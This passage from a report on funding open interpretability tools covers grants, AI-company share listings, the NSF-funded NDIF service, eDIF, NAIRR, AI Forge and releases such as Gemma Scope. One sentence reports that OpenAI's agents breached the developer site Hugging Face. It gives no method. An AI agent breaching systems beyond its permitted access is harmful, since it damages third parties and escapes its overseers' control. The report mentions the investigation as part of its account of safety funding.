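The dashboard grant had a much narrower purpose. A grant like this pays to fill a website with data but does not cover the engineers' salaries. Decode had already made about 20% of the dashboards and needed computing for the rest. Its other donors had not set aside anything for this. Nanda expected to pay at least part of the cost, although his public record of Manifund donations lists no grant under that name.

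In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed its supporters as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund "and others". Decode runs the site, so it is not really an outside donor. It also accepts donations from the public for Neuronpedia and SAELens. The site has had at least seven outside supporters since 2023, which should make it less vulnerable to losing any one of them. But the list does not show who gives most or whose support has ended, so the site could still depend heavily on one large donor.

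### Whether donors neglect maintenance

Many people who maintain software share the OpenRefine team's complaint that funders prefer new projects to upkeep. The grant records allow a rough test of whether this is true of interpretability funders.

Manifund's record of Nanda's giving lists 44 donations worth $587,394. Judging by their titles, ten of these clearly concern interpretability:

| Purpose | Donations | Total | Share |
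|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 5 | $97,400 | 78% |
| Keeping existing tools going | 2 | $19,800 | 16% |
| Training new open SAEs | 1 | $4,000 | 3% |
| Workshops | 2 | $3,000 | 2% |

The upkeep money consists of $13,000 for TransformerLens and $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects. The amount for pure maintenance is smaller, because the TransformerLens appeal centered on a new component. Nanda also has a personal stake in TransformerLens, so other regrantors probably give less to upkeep than he does.

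The right share is hard to determine. Research needs many salaries, and a library that serves hundreds of projects may need only one or two, so 16% could be enough. But $19,800 would pay for about two months of developer time at OpenRefine's lower price. The tools would have enough funding if other donors covered the remaining ten months of the year. If those donors all divided their money as Nanda does, the total for tools would depend on how many donors there are.

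The Long-Term Future Fund seems more willing to pay for maintenance. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), which copies an entry from the fund's grant database, records the $90,000 for Meyer, more than twice the fund's average grant in 2023–24. This grant, too, was partly for large changes to the code. Another Longterm Wiki entry (2026) records a single $35,000 grant for Sviatoslav Chalnev to spend six months on both interpretability research and open-source tools.

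The disagreement over a grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development suggests why maintenance can lose out on funding even when nobody objects to it. The doubters worried that the group was spreading itself too thin and that some of its websites were poor. Oliver Habryka, a manager who favoured the grant, was not especially excited by any single project either. But he had heard from many people whom the group had helped, and he believed that good infrastructure work often consists of scattered support that is hard to see from outside. A research project can promise a paper, while a maintainer has to persuade the reviewer that hundreds of small repairs were valuable taken together, even though the people who benefited may never have mentioned them.

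The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the clearest exception to the complaint. Every recommendation on its 2025 list is for general support of an organisation, a programme or a named person's research, so recipients can spend the money on maintenance. But none of the main interpretability tools is on the list. Some of the support is also conditional. Of the $276,000 recommended for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks, $206,000 was a promise to match donations from others. A maintainer with no time for fundraising would struggle to collect matching funds.

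Manifund says its regranting is meant to seed early-stage work, and advises regrantors that an organisation that has already raised $1 million should be visible to larger funders. This is sensible advice for organisations, but a library can become essential to a field without its maintainer ever building an organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund applied similar reasoning to a whole field in 2024, when it raised its standard for grants in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's detailed internal workings) because other funders had become more interested. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as mild to moderate and do not say whether it covers tools.

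The complaint fits regranting well but only partly fits the two pooled funds. The records omit rejected applications, so donors may be turning maintainers down, or maintainers may not be applying. Donors could easily find out by inviting maintainers of the most-used tools to say what a year of upkeep costs.

### Coefficient's grant to Resolution

Small interpretability projects spend months looking for sums that are tiny compared with the largest grants in AI safety. Lin's grant in 2023 lasted only three months. In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised up to $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit formerly called Sequent that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

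Coefficient is Resolution's sole funder for now, but Resolution hopes to add others once it has shown results. Neuronpedia has many supporters but much less money. Resolution can plan a large research programme and buy computing in bulk, but it would have few alternatives if Coefficient withdrew its support. Resolution also pays well above non-profit and academic rates, which may draw engineers away from the small groups that maintain tools, especially those that follow the old rule of offering 70% of an industry salary.

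The base grant includes what Resolution calls a small regranting budget. Resolution plans to use it partly for outside alignment research and partly "to give back to shared community infrastructure that we depend on". The announcement gives neither the size of the budget nor any recipients, and there is no public sign so far that any of the money has reached an interpretability tool. Such tools may never receive much of it, because Resolution also does mathematical theory and might depend more on other software. If Resolution spent 1% of its base grant on shared tools, though, the $1.08 million would cover more than four years of the budget Lin requested in 2024. Coefficient has already directly supported at least one of the tools, Neuronpedia, which lists Coefficient under its old name.

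Manifund sees the Resolution grant as proof that small early grants work. In August 2023 four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 to get started, and Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors have given away in total. This calculation reflects how much money a grantee later attracted, which is a poor proxy for the value of its research. But the grant does show that regrantors can find a group years before a large foundation backs it. Maintainers would score badly by this measure, because a library can work well without growing into a $160 million organisation.

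### Money from AI companies' shares

Share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI may greatly increase philanthropic funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). She assumes donors would spend 10% of those assets a year, or $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this would add roughly $40 billion a year to US giving. That would be an increase of about 6.5% on the 2025 total of $617.2 billion (Fortune, 2026).

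The 10% spending rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* doubts that AI donors will behave differently from earlier ones and expects them to spend at a rate closer to the minimum than the maximum. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year, half as much. Interpretability tools cost so little that the lower rate would hardly affect their funding. One ten-thousandth of $18.5 billion is $1.85 million, enough to employ 12 developers at about $150,000 each. Funding for the tools depends much more on whether the new donors, or the advisers they trust, have heard of them.

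Only one of the two companies, Anthropic, has listed. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, to begin trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported a value of $1.5 trillion at the debut. Within days the price had fallen below $83, according to *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (CP24, 2026).

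OpenAI is further behind. It filed confidentially for a listing in June (Dina 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, said only that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A large part of the projected money is therefore at least some months away.

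Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" (a derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else). Stan's example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents breached the developer site Hugging Face. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient hopes to attract many of the new donors.

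Relying on donors who hold Anthropic shares creates two risks. The first is to budgets. A foundation that holds $100 million of the shares and gives away 10% a year has $10 million to spend. If the share price halves, it has $5 million, and the groups it supports may have to lay off staff just when the company is in trouble and most needs watching. The second risk is to judgement. A donor with $50 million in shares would lose $5 million if a published finding lowered the price by 10%, and might prefer to fund research that is unlikely to produce such findings.

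But donors who have sold their shares no longer have that stake. If the foundation had sold at the higher price and kept the proceeds in cash, its budget would have stayed at $10 million, and bad news about Anthropic would not reduce it. For example, most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook, so its early AI safety grants did not have to wait for an AI company to go public.

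The reply is right about donors who have sold their shares, but few sold in Anthropic's offering. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, for just under $2 billion at the offer price, and the company issued the rest. Some holders may have sold privately before then. Others will sell later, since companies usually restrict sales by insiders for some months after a listing. Until they do, the value of their future gifts depends on the share price. The reply is harder to apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which Smith names with Coefficient as one of the two main channels for the new money, because the foundation's wealth consists largely of a stake in OpenAI. Even after selling, a former employee may still be loyal to old colleagues.

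For interpretability tools, the risk to budgets is the more serious of the two. TransformerLens and Neuronpedia mostly work with open-weight models, so they rarely produce findings about Claude or ChatGPT that could move a share price. But their maintainers need to be paid even in years when the stock market does badly. A donor could sell some shares now and fund several years in advance.

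## Government grants and shared national computing

Governments can give interpretability tools more money than most donors can, and commit it several years ahead. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million over four years for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared inference service at Northeastern University. That is 36 times what Lin asked for that year to keep Neuronpedia going for 12 months.

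### How an experiment runs on NDIF

To study Llama 3.1 405B on an ordinary research supercomputer, a researcher has to reserve a group of GPUs, copy 810 GB of weights onto them and write code to split the model between them. The experiment itself may take only two seconds. NDIF keeps models ready on its own machines, so researchers only have to send their experiments.

In the process Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a researcher writes the experiment on a laptop with the NNsight library. NNsight downloads a description of the model from Hugging Face and builds a copy with the right layers but no weights. The researcher then writes ordinary PyTorch commands that refer to this copy, for example to set three neurons to the value 10 and save the model's answer. NNsight records the commands and how they depend on each other in an "intervention graph", rather than running them immediately.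 It can also try the commands on dummy data, which catches many mistakes before the experiment leaves the laptop.

When the researcher sets `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and a server there queues it for the right model. NDIF splits a very large model into shards across many GPUs, and every shard receives the whole graph. The model runs as usual until it reaches a point the graph refers to. NDIF then gathers the activations from all the shards, runs the researcher's command, divides the result among the shards again and resumes the model.

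Suppose the model's own computation consists of values *V* and operations *A* that turn some values into others, and the experiment has its own values *V′* and operations *A′*. Two kinds of link connect them:

getters ⊆ *V* × *A′*

setters ⊆ *V′* × *A*

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a changed value back. These links must not form a loop. A researcher can use the activations of layer 5 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 20 has not been computed yet when layer 5 runs.

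NDIF returns only what the researcher asked to save, which greatly reduces the amount of data to download because activations are large. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer produces 640,000 numbers for each word, or 1.28 MB at two bytes per number. Saving all of them for a text of 10,000 words means downloading 12.8 GB. If the researcher only wants to know how much a change raised the probability of one answer, NDIF can calculate that on its own servers and return a single number.

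The graph also lets strangers safely share one copy of a model. NDIF can apply one researcher's changes for a single run and leave the original model unchanged for the next person. Garcon, Anthropic's internal system, lets researchers attach any code they like, so each needs a separate copy. A company with plenty of GPUs can provide those copies more easily than a public service can.

### Speed and waiting times

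Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF against a four-GPU machine reserved for one researcher. The test used activation patching, a standard method of copying activations from one run of a model into another. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". If NNsight replaces the activations for "Louvre" in one layer with those for "Colosseum", the completion changes to "Rome", which suggests that those activations carry the building's location.

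| Task | Exclusive use of GPUs | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Patch 8B once | 0.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Prepare Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Patch 70B once | 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start with the 70B model because it has already loaded the weights, but each run then takes 0.377 seconds longer, mostly because of communication. A researcher with exclusive use of suitable GPUs would catch up after about 114 runs, and would finish an experiment of thousands of runs sooner without NDIF. The service is most useful to people who don't have the GPUs, or who want to try a few things before committing to a long experiment.

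The timings also apply only when nobody else is in the queue. In a separate test, the team simulated up to 100 people at once, each asking for one layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B on a short prompt. The typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF ran the requests one after another. If each request took a second and 100 arrived together, the typical user would wait about 50 seconds and the last would wait 100 seconds. The team planned to run several users' prompts through the model in a single pass, which would shorten the queue without more GPUs.

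Volunteers could in principle provide such a service without a government grant, but their hardware is a poor substitute for a central host in experiments that change a model's activations. Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model over its users' own computers, much as BitTorrent spreads a file. The NDIF team found that the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed the activations. Petals had to send them to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF made the change where the model was running. The team was testing its own system, but its explanation is convincing because the extra traffic follows from the way Petals works.

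### Models and users

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and four A40s in each of six others. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are "hot", while Llama 3.1 405B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, are "warm". The labels probably mean that NDIF keeps the two smaller models running and loads the two larger ones on request. Memory is a good reason to do this. The eight H200s have about 1,128 GB in total, which cannot hold both larger models at once, because Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB and DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 GB at one byte per parameter.

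Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so NDIF's best-known models are now old. Researchers can request others, including checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Its examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. But the largest new models will be difficult to add, because a model with a trillion parameters would take up 1,000 GB of the H200 machine's memory even at one byte per parameter.

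NDIF reports that more than 100 universities and laboratories use it, and that more than 110 published papers used NDIF or NNsight. But it lists only 32 papers as having used NDIF itself. If both counts are up to date, about 70% of the papers used NNsight alone, presumably on the researchers' own computers. The free software has therefore been used in more research than the hosted models have, although some of the 32 projects might have been impossible without NDIF. Neither count measures how many groups use the service in a normal week, which largely determines whether sharing the GPUs saves money.

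### An award that ends in April 2028

NSF funds NDIF through a cooperative agreement, which gives the agency a more active role than an ordinary grant does. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record, dates the agreement from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF commits the money in stages, starting with $1,609,400. By 12 August 2025, about a third of the way through the term, it had committed $6,191,643, or 69% of the announced $9 million.

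The GPUs belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which planned to host NDIF on the AI cluster described in its article *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NSF supports NCSA's machines separately, so the full public cost is higher than $9 million, but hardware is not the largest part of it. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for a hosted model, 32 GPUs would cost $560,640 a year, about a quarter of the award's yearly average of $2.25 million.

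The award also pays for work that a computing allocation does not cover. NDIF has three software engineers, an outreach manager and five professors who lead the project, and it runs a training programme with 63 universities and colleges. Keeping the three engineers after April 2028 would cost about $450,000 a year, at $150,000 each. A basic service without the training or new research could probably run on that money and a free allocation of GPUs.

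The award has less than 17 months left, and NDIF has not announced a successor on its website. NSF could renew the award. Bau, who directs the project, suggested another possibility in 2024, when he called the NSF service a pilot for a wider system with several hosts, including commercial ones. Every host would accept the same NNsight experiments, so researchers could switch to another if one closed. A university in Germany has since tested part of this idea.

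### A European copy of NDIF

Only researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use NDIF's free computing, but anyone can install its server code. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a trial they ran at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences within a master's programme, with advice from NDIF's team. They installed the software on one server with eight 48 GB GPUs. From 29 applicants, they chose 16 researchers in seven European countries who all clearly needed heavy computing, and gave them free access from 12 May to 25 June 2025.

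The server handled very few requests at first and more than 700 a day by late June. Users rated the introduction and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and everyone who replied wanted to keep their access. About half estimated that eDIF had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third said 30% to 50%, and one person said more than 50%. These shares are consistent with only six replies, split three, two and one, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The ratings are encouraging, but people who had a bad experience may not have answered.

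The technical problems are more informative. Some downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes. Models sometimes froze, and those split across several GPUs occasionally crashed. The software could not put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 Small, which needs about a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48 GB card. The three main models had about 157 GB of weights in total but took up all 384 GB of GPU memory. Some of the spare memory was needed for activations, but much of it was wasted.

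Participants had free access to a model with 70 billion parameters but used it only occasionally, working mostly with GPT-2 and a model with 8 billion. This supports the suspicion that surveys of published papers overstate the unmet demand for large models. However, the pilot lasted only six weeks, and crashes would have discouraged people from using the largest model.

Heithoff and colleagues also tried the software on a conventional supercomputer. Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen lent them eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, four times the memory of the Ansbach server. Switching from Nvidia to AMD hardware needed only small changes, but the supercomputer's rules caused more trouble. NDIF depends on Docker, a system for packaging software, and the computing centre did not allow Docker because it can give users administrator rights. The centre also limited how long each job could run,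 but a shared inference service has to run continuously.

The same difficulty is likely to arise at many public supercomputing centres. They suit long jobs with a definite end, such as training a set of SAEs, but a government that wants a service like NDIF has to let a program run indefinitely.

After the pilot, the universities agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users. The team was negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University and still looking for long-term funding. Its grant proposals were for interfaces that let people run experiments without writing code, so even here the team sought money for a new feature before upkeep was funded.

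### The National AI Research Resource

The United States has a much broader programme for sharing computing power, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads. Government Executive (2026) reported that it began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was due to expire in January 2026. NSF is now making it permanent. Researchers and teachers apply for computing time, data, models or software, which federal agencies, universities and companies provide.

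*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre coordinates the providers, and its duties include building a single website for applications, training users and setting up a forum for them to report their needs. It must also decide with NSF which parts of the pilot should continue. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

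The $35 million award covers operations, management and coordination, but not research or buying infrastructure such as GPUs, according to GrantExec's summary, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR can help an interpretability group that needs a few weeks of computing to train new tools. It is much less help to someone like Larson, who needs a salary to keep TransformerLens working.

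NDIF might still continue as part of NAIRR. Bruch lists advances in interpretability among NAIRR's goals, NDIF names NAIRR as a supporter, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features NDIF. If NSF made NDIF a standing part of NAIRR, the operations centre could take over registration, training and user support, leaving NDIF's engineers free to work on the software. NSF's call for bids to run the centre allowed for wider duties in a later phase if the operator performed well and money was available. NSF would still have to pay the engineers from another budget, because repairing NNsight is a different job from running a website for applicants.

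### AI Forge

AI Forge, the newest US programme, directly funds interpretability research. It is a joint project of NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models and works on standards. The programme also covers AI control (keeping an AI system within limits even if it misbehaves) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail).

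Its origins were partly political. In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI plan, Bau, McGrath and colleagues argued in their submission, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, that "Dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability" and pointed to NDIF as a secure way to provide access. The plan, published in July, called for a DARPA-led programme on the three subjects. The government received thousands of submissions, so this one shouldn't be credited with the result. But it shows how interpretability researchers can appeal to an administration that cares more about competition with China than about AI safety.

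In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which it describes in its report on the programme's research challenges (DARPA, 2026). It published the report on 1 June and asked US universities to describe their capabilities and interests within three weeks. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the spending on the ground that private companies give too little attention to many problems important to national security because these problems "lack immediate commercial applications". This is close to the economic case for funding a public good.

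AI Forge funds 12-month university projects. In the first cycle, each project can receive up to $1.5 million, half the maximum that Griffin (2026) reported in June in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*. Teams must release their software under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, including in commercial products. DARPA and NSF revise the list of challenges every six months.

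These terms are attractive to a university group with a new method. One project could receive six times what Lin requested for Neuronpedia in 2024, and the licence prevents the code from staying private, as Garcon's did. Frequent revisions also make sense in a field where researchers moved from SAEs to natural language autoencoders in little more than a year.

A non-profit cannot be the main applicant. Northeastern could propose work on NNsight, but Decode Research would need a university to lead its bid for Neuronpedia. The university would have to manage the award and would probably take a share of it for overheads. The rule also excludes the maintainers of TransformerLens, who have no university backing.

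The programme does not pay for long-term maintenance either. If a team spends a $1.5 million award on a new library and releases it in the twelfth month, two years of a developer's time to maintain it would cost about $300,000, a fifth of the award, and the team would have to find that money elsewhere. The agencies will have revised their challenges twice by the end of the project, so the library may no longer match any of them. If AI Forge produces many useful tools, other funders will have more maintenance to pay for.

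### Paying for maintenance in Germany

Germany has shown that a government can pay to maintain software as well as to create it. Its Sovereign Tech Agency began in October 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, with money from the federal economics ministry. It pays people to improve open-source software that much other software depends on. The work includes replacing outdated code, fixing security problems, and writing tests and documentation. The agency has supported the FreeBSD operating system, curl (a program that transfers data over the internet) and OpenBLAS (a library for the matrix arithmetic used throughout scientific computing). It also pays individual maintainers through a fellowship, which few government programmes offer.

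In its early years the agency had a budget of roughly €10 million to €20 million a year. It invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects in the first two years, or about €380,000 per project. That average is well above Meyer's $90,000 stipend and well below the maximum for an AI Forge project. Recipients don't have to be German, and they include the American FreeBSD Foundation.

The agency usually contracts for specific work and pays as milestones are met. Taxpayers know what they are paying for, but this arrangement suits a planned overhaul better than answering users' questions every day. A maintainer whose contract ends may face the same funding gap as one whose research grant ends. The fellowship addresses this more directly, though on a much smaller scale.

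It is too early to judge the agency by its results. The number of projects and the amount spent measure its activity, and a list of completed repairs would show somewhat more. A proper evaluation would compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones and check several years later whether faults were fixed faster and whether the maintainers were still working on them. Until someone does that, the case for the German model rests mainly on its sensible way of choosing what to fund.

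Interpretability tools would probably struggle to qualify. The agency looks for components that underpin large parts of the digital economy, and about 500 public repositories use TransformerLens, far fewer than the number of products that contain curl. It would be easier for NSF to copy the agency's approach than for these tools to get the agency's money. NSF could reserve part of its AI research budget for existing tools, invite maintainers to apply directly, and judge applications by who depends on the software instead of how novel the proposal is. Even $2.25 million a year, the yearly average of NDIF's award, would pay for 15 developers at $150,000 each.

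### The conditions that come with public money

Public awards are easier to scrutinise than most private ones. Anyone can look up the size and dates of NDIF's award and how much NSF has committed, whereas most of Neuronpedia's supporters have not disclosed how much they gave. An external board of 11 members advises NDIF on strategy but does not control its budget.

The public record covers spending better than usefulness. It shows that NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025, but not how often researchers run experiments on Llama 3.1 405B.

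Rules about nationality are the clearest drawback for a worldwide research field. NDIF's computing is for people with a US connection, eDIF's pilot required a European affiliation, and AI Forge is for US universities. A student in Nairobi can install NNsight but needs an American collaborator to use NDIF's GPUs. These limits are partly justified because GPU time is scarce and one country's taxpayers pay for it. The same argument doesn't apply to software, which costs nothing to share once it exists, and neither NSF nor the German agency restricts who can use the code it pays for.

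Political priorities can change before a four-year award ends. In 2025 the US government cut funding for FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genetics, and nearly let the contract lapse for the CVE programme, which catalogues software security flaws. Interpretability has been in a better position so far because it has support from people worried about AI safety and people worried about military competition. But the second group's support comes with conditions. DARPA will favour problems that matter to the armed forces, and new limits on Chinese models could prevent a federally funded service from hosting DeepSeek-R1.

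Governments are also slow. A little over 10 months passed between the White House plan and DARPA's request for information from universities, which came before any research. A Manifund regrantor, by contrast, can send money in under a week. While the agencies were preparing the programme, Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders.

This delay harms some parts of the infrastructure less than others. Every new method still needs a running model, so a government can plan a hosting service years ahead. But it is too slow to pick the next analysis tool or rescue a maintainer whose grant ends next month. The date NDIF's funding ends is already known, so NSF could decide on a successor well before the engineers have to start looking for other jobs.

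## Money, code and trained tools from AI companies

Foundations and governments mostly give money. AI companies give both money and things that money can't easily buy, such as the code for a method their researchers have just invented. Nearly every gift creates further work for someone.

| Gift | What the recipient gets | Who bears the later upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Pay for staff and servers | The company, until the money runs out |
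| Computing credits | Time on the company's computers | The recipient |
| Code | A working program that anyone may change | The original developers, if they stay interested, and outside programmers |
| Trained tools | Files such as SAEs | Whoever hosts, labels and explains them |
| Staff time | Advice, mentoring, answers to questions | The company, while the employee keeps that job |
| Fellowships | Funding and mentoring for a researcher | Often the former fellow |

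### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, its set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). The team trained several versions of each SAE, which differ in how many features tend to be active at once, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs.

One SAE is cheap to train. On eight of Google's own chips, an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or 24 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $390, excluding the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations.

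A researcher who wants to follow a computation through a whole model needs SAEs at every layer, and Google trained them at three places in each layer. Even at a single size and setting, that makes 78 SAEs for the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, and 126 for the 9-billion-parameter model, which has 42.

Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the total is at least

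0.2 × 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 6.3 × 10²² operations

Google DeepMind (2024) also described it as about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, which gives nearly the same number. A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would need 87,500 hours, which would cost $175,000 at $2 an hour.

Storage would have been a bigger problem for an outside group. Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. Storing that much would cost $450,000 a month at the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier for Neuronpedia's archive, though Google surely pays much less for its own disks. The disks also had to be fast, because training a single SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model requires reading more than a gigabyte a second. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much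 as recomputing them once.

An outside group could have avoided most of the storage bill by training on activations as the model produced them, but it would then have had to rerun the model each time it wanted to change a setting and retrain. It would also have needed engineers who could keep hundreds of training jobs supplied with data. The $175,000 for computing alone is more than four times the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and in the same year Lin was trying to raise $250,000 to run all of Neuronpedia. A large foundation could have paid for a copy of Gemma Scope, but the usual funders of interpretability tools could hardly have afforded one.

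This explains why outsiders release tools like the SAEs that Neuronpedia added in May 2026. The independent researcher Adam Karvonen had trained them on one middle layer of each of four Alibaba Qwen models. Such SAEs are useful for finding concepts in a model, but they can't show how one layer's features lead to the next layer's.

Google DeepMind's second version, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), was larger and covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. Archiving that data at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost $2.2 million a month, enough to employ 14 developers for a year at $150,000 each.

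Even Google economised on the most expensive tools, cross-layer transcoders, in which each layer's features help to predict what that layer and all later ones will compute. This takes 210 connections in a model with 20 layers and 820 in one with 40, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. They drew their training text from the mixture Google had used for Gemma 3. Outside groups could not buy that mixture, though they could have used public text instead.

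Both sets of files have a licence that lets anyone use and adapt them if they give credit. The files need little upkeep, but most researchers first see the features on Neuronpedia's pages. Google's download page lists one employee as the contact and directs users to Neuronpedia to see what kinds of features are available. McDougall and colleagues thank Lin, Bloom and Tigges for building demonstrations, feature dashboards and teaching materials.

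Google released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. At the end of January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels and hoped to finish by 14 February. The pages covered more than 64 million features. If the pages cost a tenth of a cent per feature to make, the full set would cost more than $64,000, not counting engineers' time. Google may have paid some of this, but neither Google nor Neuronpedia has published the terms.

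Alibaba has made a similar but smaller public release. Its Qwen Scope provides SAEs for the company's own models, and in May 2026 Neuronpedia added those for one middle layer of each of three Qwen 3.5 models. David Chanin, who develops SAELens at Decode Research, wrote the code that lets SAELens load the Qwen Scope SAEs. Chinese companies now supply both open-weight models and tools for studying them, but Decode Research, the same small non-profit, again did the extra work.

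### Circuit-tracer

Gemma Scope also made possible circuit-tracer, a library that Anthropic published in May 2025. It draws Neuronpedia's graphs of how a model's features lead to an answer. The library relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict how a stage of the model's arithmetic will change the activations, rather than only rebuilding them. Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

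Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were in the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic supplied the method, and two of its researchers mentored them. Decode Research, a non-profit, built the website version. The graphs for Gemma 2 use transcoders that Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, had already paid for.

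At first, circuit-tracer supported only a few models. Version 0.3.1, which Neuronpedia announced in January 2026, can work with any model in Hugging Face's library once someone writes a simple mapping. Hanna made the change with Chanin and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, who develops NNsight at NDIF. They added an option to run circuit-tracer on NNsight and wrote dozens of new tests. Chanin and colleagues say such contributors "do the real work behind the scenes". Six months later, Neuronpedia was still thanking Hanna for keeping the library up to date.

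In some ways this project is open source at its best. The original developer stayed involved, outsiders removed a serious limitation, and Neuronpedia could offer circuit tracing on newer models without waiting for Anthropic. But taxpayers and donors have helped pay to continue what Anthropic started. Part of the work depended on NNsight, whose team has NSF funding until April 2028, and part on Decode Research's grants.

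### Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

By May 2026 Anthropic had released natural language autoencoders, paired models that describe activations in words, for the open-weight models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It also published the library for training and running them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) explains how researchers can use the autoencoders for both models through Neuronpedia. By default, researchers can make up to 120 requests an hour, each explaining up to 16 tokens. At that limit of 1,920 tokens an hour, explaining 100,000 tokens would take more than two days, but researchers can ask for a higher limit.

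Anthropic did not release the autoencoders for Claude, presumably because doing so would come close to publishing Claude itself. Each half of an autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Outsiders therefore have the method but lack the trained autoencoders they would need to check what Anthropic reports about its own models.

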